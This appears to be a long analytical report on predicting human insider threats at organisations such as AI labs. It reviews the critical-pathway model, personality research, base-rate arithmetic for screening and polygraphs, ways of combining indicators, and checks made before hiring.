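Research on surveillance in other workplaces partly supports the critics. Wilder reports that most people accept some monitoring if they find it fair and know what it involves, but that monitoring which seems aimed at control causes resentment and hidden protest. She warns that pervasive surveillance tends to drive away independent, questioning people, the kind a lab would want on its safety team. She also recommends that intelligence agencies protect their internal online forums, where staff can criticise and dissent under their own names, even though open discussion carries some risk of disclosure.

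## From fixed traits to a sequence of events

The case collections have not produced a profile that fits most offenders and leaves out most of their colleagues. A profile also does little to explain when someone offends. An engineer who was vain and quick to anger at 25 will probably be much the same at 40, so these traits can't explain why he worked honestly for 15 years and then deleted a database.

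Vetting has the same weakness when it assesses only what a person is like on the day of the check. *Comparing Insider IT Sabotage and Espionage* (Band, Cappelli and colleagues, 2006) gives two American examples. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, began spying in 1979, three years after his background investigation. Jonathan Pollard, a Navy intelligence analyst, began in 1984, five years after a routine reinvestigation. The investigators may have missed something, or they may have been right about both men at the time.

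Researchers therefore began to study what happened to insiders after they were hired. Eric Shaw, a clinical psychologist who advises American agencies on insider crime, described a "critical pathway" in a 2005 report on ten attacks by IT staff. *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, by Shaw and Sellers, presented the best-known version ten years later and extended it to spies, leakers and workplace killers. In their account, a person with certain predispositions comes under stress, behaves in ways that worry other people, gets a poor response from the organisation, and then commits a hostile act.

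### The critical pathway, stage by stage

Shaw and Sellers list five kinds of predisposition: medical or psychiatric conditions that affect judgement, difficult personality traits or poor social skills, past rule-breaking, risky contacts, and unusual travel. After John Walker, the Navy spy whose arrest led to the founding of PERSEREC, burgled a petrol station in 1955, a judge let him choose between jail and the military. Hanssen's family had two generations of police corruption, which he said had "really lowered the bar" for him.

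Alcohol is another of their examples. In a study they cite, 20 of 24 convicted American spies had drinking problems. But nine of the 24 reportedly drank more while they were spying, so the spying may have caused some of the drinking.

Some of these categories are broad enough to cover much of a technology company's staff. Risky contacts include any dealings with a competitor before the person was hired, even if a previous job explains them. At an AI company, this category would include every researcher who came from another lab.

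A stressor in this scheme can be a good or bad event, as long as it forces the person to adjust. Thomas Dolce, a civilian employee of the US Army, said he did most of his spying during the three years when his wife was dying of cancer, soon after his mother's sudden death. Shaw and Sellers also report that 78% of insiders had at least one bad experience at work before they first contacted a foreign government, and 92% had one before they handed over any information.

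Those two figures come from an unpublished manuscript and are weaker evidence than they seem. The bad experiences include a poor performance review, a stressful workplace and trouble with colleagues, which most people have at some point. The share would also rise between the first contact and the handover simply because more time had passed.

Concerning behaviours are breaches of rules, policy or professional conduct that managers or coworkers could notice. For example, Pollard threatened to sue his supervisor and falsely claimed to have been kidnapped and tortured, and Hanssen broke into his supervisor's computer. A predisposition that shows during employment also counts as a concerning behaviour, so heavy drinking is a predisposition (the first stage) before a person is hired and a concerning behaviour (the third stage) afterwards.

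The organisation can make matters worse by neglecting a problem or by handling it clumsily. The US Army neglected repeated warnings about Chelsea Manning, the analyst who gave a huge store of classified files to WikiLeaks in 2010. It ignored a supervisor's recommendation to discharge her and a psychologist's advice not to deploy her. After she had a violent episode and was demoted, it took away her weapon but not her access to the files. Shaw and Sellers describe a case of possible clumsy handling, in which a chief information officer was fired for spying on executives' messages and hacked the company several years later. He blamed the security staff for humiliating him when he was fired, but he may have said so to excuse the hacking.

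They also write that dismissed employees committed more than 80% of the sabotage of critical infrastructure systems. This is hard to reconcile with the 2005 study by Keeney and colleagues, in which employers had fired only about 14 of the 49 saboteurs. Dismissal may well be dangerous, but the case files do not show that it comes before most sabotage.

Insiders usually prepare before the hostile act, for example by doing research, rehearsing or trying to gain more access. Other people do not always notice this preparation. In a study of insider attacks in the financial sector, the planning was noticeable in 37% of cases, and in 31% someone else had specific information about what the insider intended or was doing.

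An invented engineer, Peter, who runs training jobs at an AI company, shows how the stages fit together and where the path could stop.

| Stage | What happens to Peter | How the path could end harmlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Predispositions | He takes criticism badly and broke security rules in his last job | He does good work for years and never harms anyone |
| Stressors | His marriage breaks up, and a reorganisation gives his project to a colleague | Friends help him through the divorce, and he comes to prefer his new project |
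| Concerning behaviours | He insults the colleague in meetings and gives himself access to a system he doesn't need | A coworker takes him aside, and he apologises and gives up the access |
| Poor organisational response | His manager ignores the extra access and removes him from the team by email | The manager asks what is wrong, removes the access and finds him other work, or Peter takes a job elsewhere |
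| Hostile act | After two weeks of planning, he deletes the team's saved models | He thinks better of it, or someone he has told reports the plan |

Shaw and Sellers claim that the risk rises as these factors accumulate, that the factors appear in roughly this order, and that very few employees show all of them. Even an employee who shows them all can leave the path. Nobody has counted how many people leave the path at each stage, so an employer who finds someone at the third stage cannot say how likely an attack is.

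### What saboteurs and spies have in common

A single pathway for every kind of insider makes sense only if their crimes develop in a similar way. Band and colleagues, including Shaw and researchers from CERT and PERSEREC, had looked at this question in 2006. They compared 30 sabotage cases, chosen from CERT and PERSEREC files, with nine espionage cases and built models of sabotage, of espionage, and of what the two shared.

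They reported six features common to both crimes: risky predispositions, stressful events, visible worrying behaviour, telltale actions on computer systems, rule-breaking that the organisation ignored or missed, and weak access controls. These are much the same as the features in CERT's model of sabotage.

From this, Band and colleagues argued that sabotage and espionage are variations on the same behaviour, and that the same safeguards might work against both. The choice of cases weakens this conclusion. PERSEREC picked the nine spies from a database of more than 150 espionage events because they had used IT systems. Spies who use computers to find and copy secrets will leave computer evidence and benefit from weak electronic controls, as saboteurs do. A spy who stole paper documents might have shared fewer of the six features.

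The common model is also very general. The researchers sometimes had to describe events more abstractly than the separate models did before the two would match, and they found that the differences lay in the details an observer could see. Those details matter most to a security team. "Concerning behaviour" may cover both a saboteur shouting at a coworker and a spy taking unreported trips abroad, but learning to notice the shouting does not teach a manager to notice the trips.

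Theft fit this pattern less well. CERT's researchers doubted that one model could describe sabotage, fraud and the theft of confidential information in enough detail to be useful. Their later study of 48 thefts supports this doubt, since few of the thieves had seemed dissatisfied with their jobs. Band and colleagues were also cautious about prediction, calling their models descriptive and asking for research on how common the risk factors are compared with actual insider crimes.

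### Personality, ordinary misconduct and insider attacks

Much of the research on predispositions concerns the "dark triad", three traits that psychologists often study together. Two of them, psychopathy and narcissism (an inflated sense of self-importance and a need for admiration), are also on Wilder's list of traits found in spies. The third, Machiavellianism, is the calculating manipulation of other people. Researchers also point to low agreeableness, meaning little warmth or concern for others.

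PERSEREC reviewed this work when the US defence department was considering psychological tests for most or all applicants. For the review, *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening*, Baweja, McGrath and colleagues (2019) searched the unclassified literature and interviewed nine experts. They said there was "unequivocal" evidence that predispositions are relevant to insider attacks. However, much of the strongest evidence in their review is about more ordinary kinds of misconduct.

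People who score high on the dark triad, and on psychopathy in particular, are more likely to abuse drugs, commit crimes, drive badly, bully others and lie when the stakes are high. In a 2006 study that the review cites, customer service staff who were more agreeable and conscientious broke workplace norms less often, partly because they were more satisfied with their jobs. Misconduct of this kind is common enough for researchers to compare high and low scorers in a normal workforce.

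Insider attacks are too rare for researchers to establish reliably which traits predict them. Baweja and colleagues found few studies with psychological data on people who had committed such attacks, and those studies often relied on assessments made after the event. A psychologist who knows that a man sold secrets may be more likely to see him as a narcissist. Most of the other evidence comes from case studies, which cannot show how strongly a trait is linked to attacks or whether the link holds for other people.

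Whatever predicts bullying or absence may also predict sabotage, though more weakly, when the saboteur has already quarrelled with colleagues. It is less likely to predict spying by someone like Ana Montes, whom the Defense Intelligence Agency promoted, or theft by a researcher who quietly takes files to a new job, because both have good reason to behave well at work.

Earlier claims about computer specialists have the same problem. In 1998 Shaw, Keven Ruby and Jerrold Post described the psychology of dangerous insiders in information technology. Baweja and colleagues cite that work for the claims that introversion, low agreeableness, a sense of entitlement, poor social skills and a tendency to frustration raise the risk. But their review notes that introversion and narcissism are common, so using them to predict attacks would flag many harmless people.

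The traits also conflict with one another. The review lists the charm and social ease of Machiavellian people alongside the isolation and awkwardness of people with poor social skills. Shaw and Sellers similarly include both extremely shy people and bullies. Each description may fit some offenders, but a list that includes both charming and awkward people leaves out very few people.

Baweja and colleagues expected the links between individual traits and attacks to be small on average, and they could not tell how high a score would have to be to matter. They concluded that testing every applicant would be premature.

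### What tests of the pathway have found

Shaw and Sellers admitted in 2015 that the ability to predict who would commit a harmful act was "not well established". In the preface to the 2019 review, PERSEREC's director, Eric Lang, likewise called the pathway a descriptive framework, not a predictive model.

Shaw and Sellers nevertheless suggested giving employees points for each risk factor and comparing their totals with those of known offenders. Shaw (2024) describes an application called Pathfinder that does this, comparing each person's score with "known bad" scores. An analyst needs about two hours per case. After colleagues complained about the time, Shaw and the psychologist Mark Lenzenweger produced a 20-minute version. Shaw reports that different analysts give similar scores and that the short version's results closely match the long one's. Neither finding shows that the scores predict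 who will attack.

The pathway's developers acknowledge that much of it remains untested. Their scoring mostly adds up the factors with equal weight, though recent stressors count more than old ones, and they accept that this is an assumption. A divorce and a grudge together might create far more risk than the sum of their separate risks, or risk might stay low until the total score passes some threshold. The developers also don't know how long a stressor should count. Aldrich Ames grew up with an alcoholic father and had money troubles shortly before he began to spy, and nobody knows how much weight each deserves. Researchers have done little systematic work on how an employer's response raises the risk, or on what takes people off the path.

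Their proposed test would compare the scores of three groups: people with no history of insider acts, people who were suspected and then cleared, and people who were charged and, if possible, convicted. The developers have run a similar pilot, although its middle group was people referred for investigation, whether or not they were later cleared. The average scores were 14.8 for "known good" people, 27.0 for those referred and 51.7 for "known bad" cases from the archives.

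This is the pathway's most direct comparison between offenders and other people, and the scores rise in the expected order. But the developers published only the averages, not the size of the groups or how much their scores overlapped. If many harmless people scored above 40, the test would be much less useful than the averages suggest. The result is also partly circular, because colleagues refer people for investigation over worrying behaviour, which itself adds to the score. Archived cases have usually been fully investigated, so their files record drinking, debts and quarrels that nobody has looked for in the "known good" group. The developers promised a full report, but Shaw gives no new comparison in his 2024 account.

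In another pilot, they repeatedly scored people who went on to commit an insider act, and the totals rose as the act approached. Other employees' scores may rise just as steeply during a bad year and then fall again, and only a study that also followed those employees could distinguish the two patterns.

Shaw and other colleagues have also studied disgruntlement in written messages, which they define as expressing much more anger, blame and victimhood than one's peers do. Shaw reports that disgruntlement distinguishes employees who have shown signs of insider risk from those who are merely unhappy. This comparison is more useful than one with contented staff, because the hard part for an employer is telling which angry employees pose a risk. But people who show signs of risk do not necessarily commit an attack, so the finding is better evidence of who will worry a security team than of who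 will do harm.

The developers accept that the pathway will miss quiet offenders, and they give Montes as an example. In the 2015 article, however, Shaw and Sellers had used her as an example of visible concerning behaviour, because she reportedly walked out of an urgent Pentagon meeting and alienated colleagues. Both descriptions may be fair, but if the same case can show both a visible warning and the lack of one, an analyst working backwards from an arrest will nearly always find something that fits the pathway.

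Additions to the pathway could make this easier still. Shaw now counts mergers, redundancies and community-wide events such as the Covid-19 pandemic among the stressors. A merger surely affects employees, but everyone at the company goes through it, so it cannot help identify which of them is dangerous. It may help the security team judge when to be more alert.

Practitioners have adopted the pathway despite the lack of proof. Shaw says that more than 2,000 of them have trained in it, and Fordham University's *Critical Pathway to Insider Risk Conference* offered a certification course in November 2026. The developers' company earns money from such training. The pathway's popularity is not evidence that its scores are accurate, though practitioners may still find it valuable because using it leads them to consider a person's circumstances and the employer's mistakes.

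### Whether deviance is the only route

Shaw and Sellers write that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts". This is hard to test, because anyone who commits a hostile act can be called badly adjusted afterwards. They add that only a small minority of people with the predispositions ever offend, which is easy to believe because personality disorders alone affect about one American in ten.

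It is also doubtful that theft requires an abnormal personality. In surveys by two security companies, 63% of employees (Code42, 2019) and 45% (Tessian, 2020) said they had taken data from an old employer to a new one. Both companies sell protection against data loss, and much of this data was probably trivial, but about half of respondents still admitted to taking it.

Other psychologists have proposed a rival model with three paths, based on ordinary social behaviour. People on the unintentional path are loyal but careless, and the psychologists expect this path to be the most common. People on the ambivalent path are torn between their employer and something else, such as a family, a country or a moral principle. People on the intentional path mean to act against the organisation, whether to benefit themselves, take revenge or help others. People can move between paths as their circumstances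 change.

The ambivalent path is the model's main addition. Most people want to think of themselves as decent, and they feel uncomfortable when their conduct conflicts with their values. An employee who comes to believe that her employer is doing wrong can ease this discomfort by changing her mind, by leaving, or by deciding that leaking is the honourable thing to do. The paper's example is Reality Winner, a contractor who leaked a secret report on Russian interference in the 2016 American election. She had not got the overseas fieldwork she wanted, and had formally complained that the office televisions always showed Fox News. The complaint looks like a concerning behaviour in the critical pathway, but in the rival model it is a sign of divided loyalty, and an employer might respond by dealing with the complaint.

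The two models are closer than this contrast suggests. In the critical pathway, the employer is also partly to blame, and the model's developers accept that insiders can reach the same act by different routes and that not all of them are disgruntled. But they say they have rarely found a greedy or ideological insider who had not also become disgruntled at work, especially when they looked beyond the obvious signs. An investigator who searched hard enough could probably find some disgruntlement in almost any employee's history.

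The rival model is no better tested. The paper proposing it describes the risk factors for each path as hypothetical, and says that establishing which path a past offender was on would require measurements taken at the time. Some of the factors would also be hard to use. Low conscientiousness is listed for the unintentional path and high conscientiousness for the intentional one, so a careful, well-organised engineer would look like a lower risk on the first path and a higher risk on the second. Linwei Ding, the Google engineer convicted of stealing trade secrets, would presumably belong on the intentional path, among those who act for their own benefit, but Google could have put him there only after discovering what he had copied.

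## Why rare acts are hard to predict

When very few employees ever commit an insider act, even a fairly accurate test will flag mostly innocent people, because there are so many more of them. This applies equally to a personality questionnaire, a manager's list of warning signs and monitoring software.

Suppose a company has N employees and a base rate of b. It then has N × b offenders, and a test with sensitivity s flags N × b × s of them. The company also has N × (1 − b) innocent employees, and a test with specificity c wrongly flags a share 1 − c of those. Dividing the flagged offenders by everyone flagged gives the positive predictive value (PPV). N cancels out, which leaves:

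PPV = (b × s) ÷ [(b × s) + (1 − b) × (1 − c)]

A hypothetical company has 5,000 employees, five of whom will commit a harmful insider act in the next few years. It screens all of them with a test that has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, which would be very good for this kind of test. The test flags four of the five offenders, but it also flags 5% of the 4,995 innocent employees, or about 250 people. Only four of the 254 flags, about 1.6%, are correct. If the company dismissed everyone flagged, it would lose more than 60 innocent people for each offender.

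In this example, a flagged person is more than 98% likely to be innocent, even with a specificity of 95%. Specificity is the share of innocent people who are not flagged, not the probability that a flagged person is guilty.

Catching all five offenders would raise the share of correct flags only to about 2%. For half of the flags to be right, the test could wrongly flag no more than four of the 4,995 innocent employees, which requires a specificity of about 99.92%. Axelsson found in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is also what limits the performance of software that looks for break-ins to computer systems.

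Monitoring software also accumulates false alarms because it repeats the test. If it checks each of the 5,000 employees once a day with a specificity of 99.9%, it will produce about five false alarms a day, or 1,250 in a working year.

### What a likelihood ratio adds

The same calculation is easier with odds. After a flag, the odds that a person is an offender equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. For the invented test, the ratio is 80% divided by 5%, or 16. The odds rise from 1 to 999 to 16 to 999, which is again a probability of about 1.6%. A ratio of 16 is strong evidence by the standards of this field, but the starting odds are so low that a flagged person is still very unlikely to be an offender.

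Most traits in the case files are much weaker evidence than this. Sex, for example, is about as poor a predictor of sabotage as it is of spying. Keeney and colleagues found that 96% of saboteurs were men. According to the Department of Labor's *Nontraditional Occupations for Women in 2002*, women made up 24.9% of American computer programmers that year, so about 75% were men. The likelihood ratio for being male is therefore 96 divided by 75, or about 1.3. If 1 programmer in 1,000 is a future saboteur, the chance for a male programmer is about 1 in 780.

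The result depends somewhat on the comparison group. Men were about 69% of mathematical and computer scientists in 2002, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which gives a ratio of 1.4. They were about 63% of all staff in the EEOC's *2002 EEO-1 Aggregate Report for Computer programming services*, which gives a ratio of 1.5. The second group is a poor match for the saboteurs because it includes office and clerical workers, about three-quarters of them women, while most of the saboteurs held technical jobs. Even a ratio of 1.5 raises the chance only to about 1 in 650.

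Being a woman lowers the chance more sharply, to roughly 1 in 6,000. That estimate is based on about two female saboteurs, so one or two more cases would change it a lot. Even if it is accurate, a rule that flagged every man would flag three-quarters of the innocent programmers.

In the sabotage study, 80% of the offenders had worried someone beforehand. How well this sign predicts sabotage depends heavily on the share of harmless colleagues who also worried someone, and that figure is missing. The table repeats the calculation for the invented company under different assumptions about that share.

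| Share of harmless colleagues who behave this way (assumed) | Likelihood ratio | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 | 250 | 1.6% |
| 20% | 4 | 999 | 0.4% |
| 40% | 2 | 1,998 | 0.2% |
| 80% | 1 | 3,996 | 0.1% |

The 0.1% in the last row is the same as the base rate, so the company learns nothing. The sabotage study is compatible with all four rows.

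A sign that few offenders show can be much better evidence than one that many show. A fifth of the saboteurs had made a direct threat. If only 1 harmless employee in 1,000 ever makes one, threats are 200 times as common among saboteurs (a likelihood ratio of 200). At the invented company, flagging everyone who made a threat would then pick out one offender and about five innocent people, so about one flag in six would be right. The 1 in 1,000 figure is again an assumption, and a company would need to measure the real rate. But ranking warning signs by how many offenders showed them would put lateness and quarrels above threats, which is probably the wrong order.

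### The polygraph calculation

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) is the best-known application of this arithmetic to real security screening. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The US Department of Energy used polygraphs to screen staff at its nuclear weapons laboratories, and the council, which advised the government on science, reviewed the evidence that they worked.

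The council imagined giving a polygraph test to 10,000 employees, including 10 spies. It assumed the test had an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. This was deliberately generous, since the council doubted that polygraph screening could be so accurate in practice. It then calculated the results for two different thresholds for failing the test.

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Innocent people who fail | Spies who pass | Share of failures who are spies |
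|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Lenient, to avoid false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 | 4.9% |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, an agency needs a more accurate test. The council concluded that polygraph screening left the department with an unacceptable choice between accusing too many loyal employees and missing too many spies. It added that the figures apply to any technique of similar accuracy, so software and psychological tests that are about as accurate would present the same choice.

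The same test gives much better results when guilt is common, as it may be in a criminal investigation. If 5,000 of the 10,000 people were guilty, 83% to 98% of those who failed would be guilty, depending on the threshold. The council found that the base rate, the share of people tested who are guilty, affects the number of false alarms per correct detection far more than the test's accuracy does. An appendix from the National Academies, the council's parent organisation, gives figures for a test that catches half of the guilty. With an accuracy index of 0.80, the test produces 232 false alarms per correct detection when 1 person in 1,000 is guilty, and about two when 1 in 10 is. Raising the index to 0.90 still leaves 70 false alarms per correct detection when 1 person in 1,000 is guilty.

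Passing the polygraph also only slightly lowers the chance that a person is a spy. With the lenient threshold, eight of the 9,959 people who pass are spies, or about 1 in 1,245, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the test. Yet the council met officials at several agencies who seemed to believe that passing cleared a person of suspicion. An agency that relaxes its other precautions as a result could end up less secure than if it had never used the polygraph.

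The council accepted that polygraph screening might deter spies or prompt confessions, but those benefits come from people's belief that the machine works. The council found no evidence that a working polygraph draws out more confessions than a fake one that people believe is real.

The Department of Energy later cut its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing fewer people produces fewer false alarms. A failed test becomes stronger evidence of spying only if spies are more common in the smaller group. That is plausible for the posts a foreign service most wants to reach, but nobody can confirm it from the polygraph results.

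### How rare insider acts are

The rate of 1 in 1,000 in these examples is an assumption. The council wrote that nobody ever knows the actual base rate in a screening programme, although rough bounds are possible. It counted one major spy caught at the FBI among perhaps 100,000 agents in the bureau's history. Even if ten had spied, the rate would be only 1 in 10,000 over whole careers. For American security agencies in general, the council thought the rate of major threats was almost certainly far less than 1%. It expected unauthorised disclosure of secrets, including "pillow talk", to be much more common than spying or sabotage.

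These bounds come from government agencies, which vet their staff. Case collections and company surveys do not provide similar bounds for technology firms, because neither includes a count of the employees who could have offended. An AI lab may also attract more foreign spies than an ordinary software company, so an industry-wide average could understate its risk.

The base rate also depends heavily on which act the company is trying to predict. With the invented test, 0.16% of flags would be right at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, and 14% at 1 in 100. About half of the employees in the two security companies' surveys admitted taking some data to a new job, and at that base rate 94% of flags would be right. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 94% figure even though the test is almost useless for finding spies.

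Trials on simulated data can mislead buyers in the same way. If a developer simulates a workforce of 1,000 in which 70 people are malicious, the same test will flag 56 of the 70 and about 47 innocent people. More than half of its flags will be correct, compared with 1.6% at the invented company. Buyers should therefore ask for the test's sensitivity and specificity, and recalculate the predictive value with a more realistic base rate.

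A company can use its own history to set a loose upper limit on its rate of sabotage. Suppose a firm of 5,000 has found no saboteur in ten years, or 50,000 employee-years. A standard statistical rule gives about 95% confidence that the yearly rate is below 3 in 50,000 employees. But this limit covers only sabotage the firm would have discovered, and a quiet theft of files might never appear in its records.

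### Combining several indicators

Since single indicators are weak, employers want to combine them. Whether this helps depends on how they combine them and on how closely the indicators are related.

Suppose the invented company has two indicators, each with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. It could flag anyone who shows either sign, which the National Research Council calls parallel testing, or only people who show both, which has the same effect as what the council calls serial testing. If either sign is enough, the council's arithmetic for independent tests multiplies the two specificities, so the combined specificity falls. If both are required, it multiplies the two sensitivities and the two false alarm rates, so the company misses more offenders but flags far fewer innocent people.

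| Rule | Offenders flagged, out of 5 | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either sign, independent | 4.8 | 487 | 1% |
| Both signs, independent | 3.2 | 12 | 20% |
| Both signs, closely related | 3.6 | 125 | 2.8% |

The numbers of offenders include fractions because they are averages. The "either" rule flags more innocent people as the list of warning signs grows. If a company uses ten independent signs and flags anyone who shows at least one, it will flag about 40% of its innocent staff, or some 2,000 people. Lists in the insider literature often have many more than ten signs.

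Requiring both signs predicts much better than requiring one if the signs are independent among offenders and among innocent people, because their likelihood ratios then multiply. Two ratios of 16 make 256, which raises the probability that an employee is an offender from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 5. But real warning signs are rarely independent. An employee who quarrels with her manager is likely to get a bad performance review, since the manager writes it, and someone going through a divorce may be short of money and drinking more.

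The last row of the table assumes that, among people who show the first sign, 90% of offenders and 50% of innocent people also show the second. Each sign by itself still has a ratio of 16. But once the company knows about the quarrel, the bad review has a ratio of only 90 divided by 50, or 1.8. An analyst who multiplied 16 by 16 would think that one flag in five was right, when the true figure is about one in 36. Scoring systems that give points for each stressor and concerning behaviour can make a similar mistake by counting the effects of one bad year several times.

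A statistical model could in principle learn how the signs are related, but it would need many cases, because the number of possible combinations doubles with each added yes-or-no indicator. Ten indicators can combine in 1,024 ways, and twenty in more than a million. According to the council, medical studies of this kind typically use at least several hundred people in each group. The sabotage study had 49 cases and several hundred questions about each, and the defence department's collection has 392 variables for 83 people.

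A model built on so few cases will include patterns that exist only by chance. A researcher who compares offenders with other staff on 400 irrelevant traits, at the usual 5% significance level, should expect about 20 of them to look important. A model that relies on such traits performs well on the original cases and badly on new ones. The council's rule of thumb is that this error becomes negligible only when there are at least ten times as many cases as candidate variables.

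Researchers can get a more realistic estimate of a model's accuracy by leaving out some cases, building the model on the rest and testing it on the ones they left out. They have to choose the variables again each time they leave cases out, but the council notes that they often don't. The best test uses entirely new cases, but a field with so few offenders lacks them.

The FBI's experience suggests that this is a practical problem too. Dark Reading's *5 Lessons From The FBI Insider Threat Program* reports that the bureau once tried to predict which employees would turn malicious, and that the resulting system was statistically worse than random. Patrick Reidy, the FBI official who described the failure, gave no figures that would let others check the claim. The result is consistent with a model built on too few cases, although poor data or a badly chosen target could also explain it.

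### When a weak signal justifies a second look

The best counterargument is that a company can respond to a flag with a quick check rather than a dismissal or an accusation. In the first example, the test narrowed the search from 5,000 people to 254, who included four of the five offenders. Each flagged person's 1.6% chance of guilt is far too low to justify firing them, but it may justify spending two hours checking whether their downloads match their work.

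We assume that the second look has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 98%, and that its errors are unrelated to the first test's errors. The staff times below are also assumptions.

| Stage | People examined | Still flagged afterwards | Staff time | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check of company records | 5,000 | 4 offenders, 250 innocent | 250 hours, at 3 minutes each | Misses one offender; examines everyone's records |
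| Analyst compares activity with the person's duties | 254 | 3 offenders, 5 innocent | 508 hours, at 2 hours each | Misses another offender; 250 innocent people come under closer scrutiny |

After the second stage, three of the eight people still flagged are offenders. Fully investigating those eight, at 40 hours each, takes another 320 hours and brings the total to 1,078. Fully investigating all 254 people immediately would take more than 10,000 hours. The second stage saves over 9,000 hours and spares 245 innocent people a full investigation, but it misses one more offender. If that offender could steal the weights of a leading AI model, the company might reasonably choose a more sensitive second stage that takes more hours.

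Doctors use the same method when they follow a suspicious mammogram with a biopsy. The council objected that polygraph screening has no equivalent of the biopsy, because no known test is accurate enough to separate spies from everyone else who fails. A technology company can sometimes run a follow-up test, such as looking for the copies when it suspects that someone is copying files. Google could have tested Linwei Ding this way by searching his activity logs, but its investigator relied on his answers.

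That advantage disappears when the company tries to predict an act nobody has started. An employee who will steal files next year has left no copies to find, so an analyst can only collect more information about the person's mood, debts or marriage. Much of that information will be related to whatever caused the first flag, so the second stage will repeat many of the first stage's mistakes. Two-stage screening is therefore much better at finding a theft in progress than at predicting one.

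A company can also accumulate weak evidence over time. Chivers, Clark and colleagues, in *Knowing Who to Watch*, propose keeping a long-term estimate for each person or computer of how likely it is to be the source of an attack, so that a slow attack eventually stands out from the background noise. Like other ways of combining evidence, this method can be misled by repeated false alarms. An engineer whose job requires working at night will set off the same false alarm every week, and a system that treats each alarm as new evidence will keep raising its estimate of how likely he is to be an attacker.

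Companies can reduce false alarms by screening fewer people at first. Baweja and colleagues recommended that any wider psychological screening in the defence department begin with people in the highest-risk positions and use the results to choose smaller groups for fuller evaluation. At the invented company, limiting the first stage to the 500 people with access to the most valuable systems would reduce the false alarms from 250 to about 25, but it would also miss any offender outside that group.

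The argument for a second look also depends on the review being cheap, quick and harmless to innocent people. A flag harms them if their manager hears of it, if it delays a promotion, or if it stays on file after the analyst has found nothing. The council cites an earlier commission, which reported that the CIA at one point had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. The officers involved were in practice suspended, some for years, and the effect on morale was "devastating".

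## Screening before hiring

Employers have to screen applicants using records, people who know the applicant, and the applicant's own answers, because there are no downloads or access logs to examine yet. Someone who applies intending to abuse their access is already deceiving the employer, so a check may expose them. But deliberate infiltration accounted for only 6% of the incidents in CPNI's 2013 study. Most insiders seem to form that intention after they join, and a check can catch them only if something in their past points to what they will do later.

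### The checks most applicants meet

Employers should confirm an applicant's identity first, because other checks, such as a criminal record check, are useless if they cover the wrong person. Comparing the applicant's face with their documents, and doing so again on the first day of work, can expose people like the North Koreans who got technology jobs under false names, but not a plant who applies under their real name. Identity checks could therefore have prevented at most 6% of CPNI's cases.

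An employer can confirm education and work history by contacting universities and former employers. This catches invented degrees and jobs, which show that the applicant is willing to lie to get hired. But padding a CV is very different from stealing files, and the case studies don't show how much more common it is among offenders than among other employees. Linwei Ding would have passed this check because his master's degree and experience at chip-design companies were real.

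References could reveal more than records, because a former manager may know things that no file contains. In the 2005 sabotage study, far more of the saboteurs had worried someone beforehand than had a formal disciplinary record. However, that behaviour mostly came to light at the company the saboteur later attacked, and the study does not show whether previous employers had seen anything similar. Many employers also confirm only dates and job titles because they fear a lawsuit. An employer can guard against fake references, like the one prosecutors said Ding used, by finding the referee's contact details independently.

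A criminal record check would have missed most of the known saboteurs, since only 30% had been arrested before. A check that shows only convictions would probably have found even fewer. The value of the check also depends on how common arrests are among similar workers, which the study did not measure. If 15% of them had been arrested, the likelihood ratio would be 2, and an arrest would raise the chance that an applicant is a future saboteur from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 500. If 30% had, an arrest would not change that chance. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging an OpenAI conference room, had no criminal record.

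Employers use credit checks to look for unpaid debts and bankruptcies, which might make someone easier to bribe. Money is a common motive among American spies, but Aldrich Ames was already a CIA officer when he feared bankruptcy, so a check at hiring would have come too early. Ana Montes took no salary from Cuba, so any debts she had would have been irrelevant. Debt is also common among recent graduates, and rejecting everyone who has it would exclude many harmless applicants.

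Conflict-of-interest checks cover second jobs, stakes in competitors, and ties to foreign institutions. Company registers can confirm some answers, but others depend on the applicant's honesty. Most of the thieves in CERT's study had a new job or a competing company by the time of the theft. Most of them probably made those plans after joining the firm they stole from, as Ding did, so an employer needs to ask again every year or so.

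Export-control checks have the narrower purpose of establishing a person's legal status, which is little guide to their honesty. Under American rules, showing certain technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it, so the employer may need a government licence first. It generally doesn't need one for permanent residents. The check would therefore have raised no concern about Ding or Alfozan, both permanent residents, or about Chenguang Gong, the American citizen who took missile-detection technology.

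An interview lets the employer ask about gaps and contradictions found by other checks. It is much less reliable for judging character, since a charming manipulator may come across better than an awkward but honest applicant. Google's investigator interviewed Ding about a specific suspicion, with evidence in the company's logs, and still believed him. More realistically, the employer can use the interview to explain who will own the applicant's work, what they may publish and how much control they will have. CERT's models of sabotage and theft both involve disappointed expectations, and an employer can correct some mistaken expectations before the person starts. Nobody has tested whether this prevents attacks.

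### Psychological assessment

The 2019 PERSEREC review also examined whether psychological screening would work in practice. Baweja and colleagues interviewed eight clinical psychologists and one social-personality psychologist by telephone between December 2018 and April 2019. One of the nine worked in the defence department and the others at different federal agencies. All nine thought the department should test more applicants, but not every applicant. Their support is unsurprising, since the team had chosen them for their expertise in psychological assessment. The team acknowledges that people from other fields might have different views.

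Many American police forces already assess every candidate psychologically. The Federal Aviation Administration gives all prospective air traffic controllers the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long questionnaire about personality and psychiatric symptoms. Applicants whose scores exceed certain thresholds go on to a second stage, which may include a clinical interview. These employers use the tests mainly to judge whether someone is fit for a demanding job, so their use does not show that the tests can identify future spies or saboteurs.

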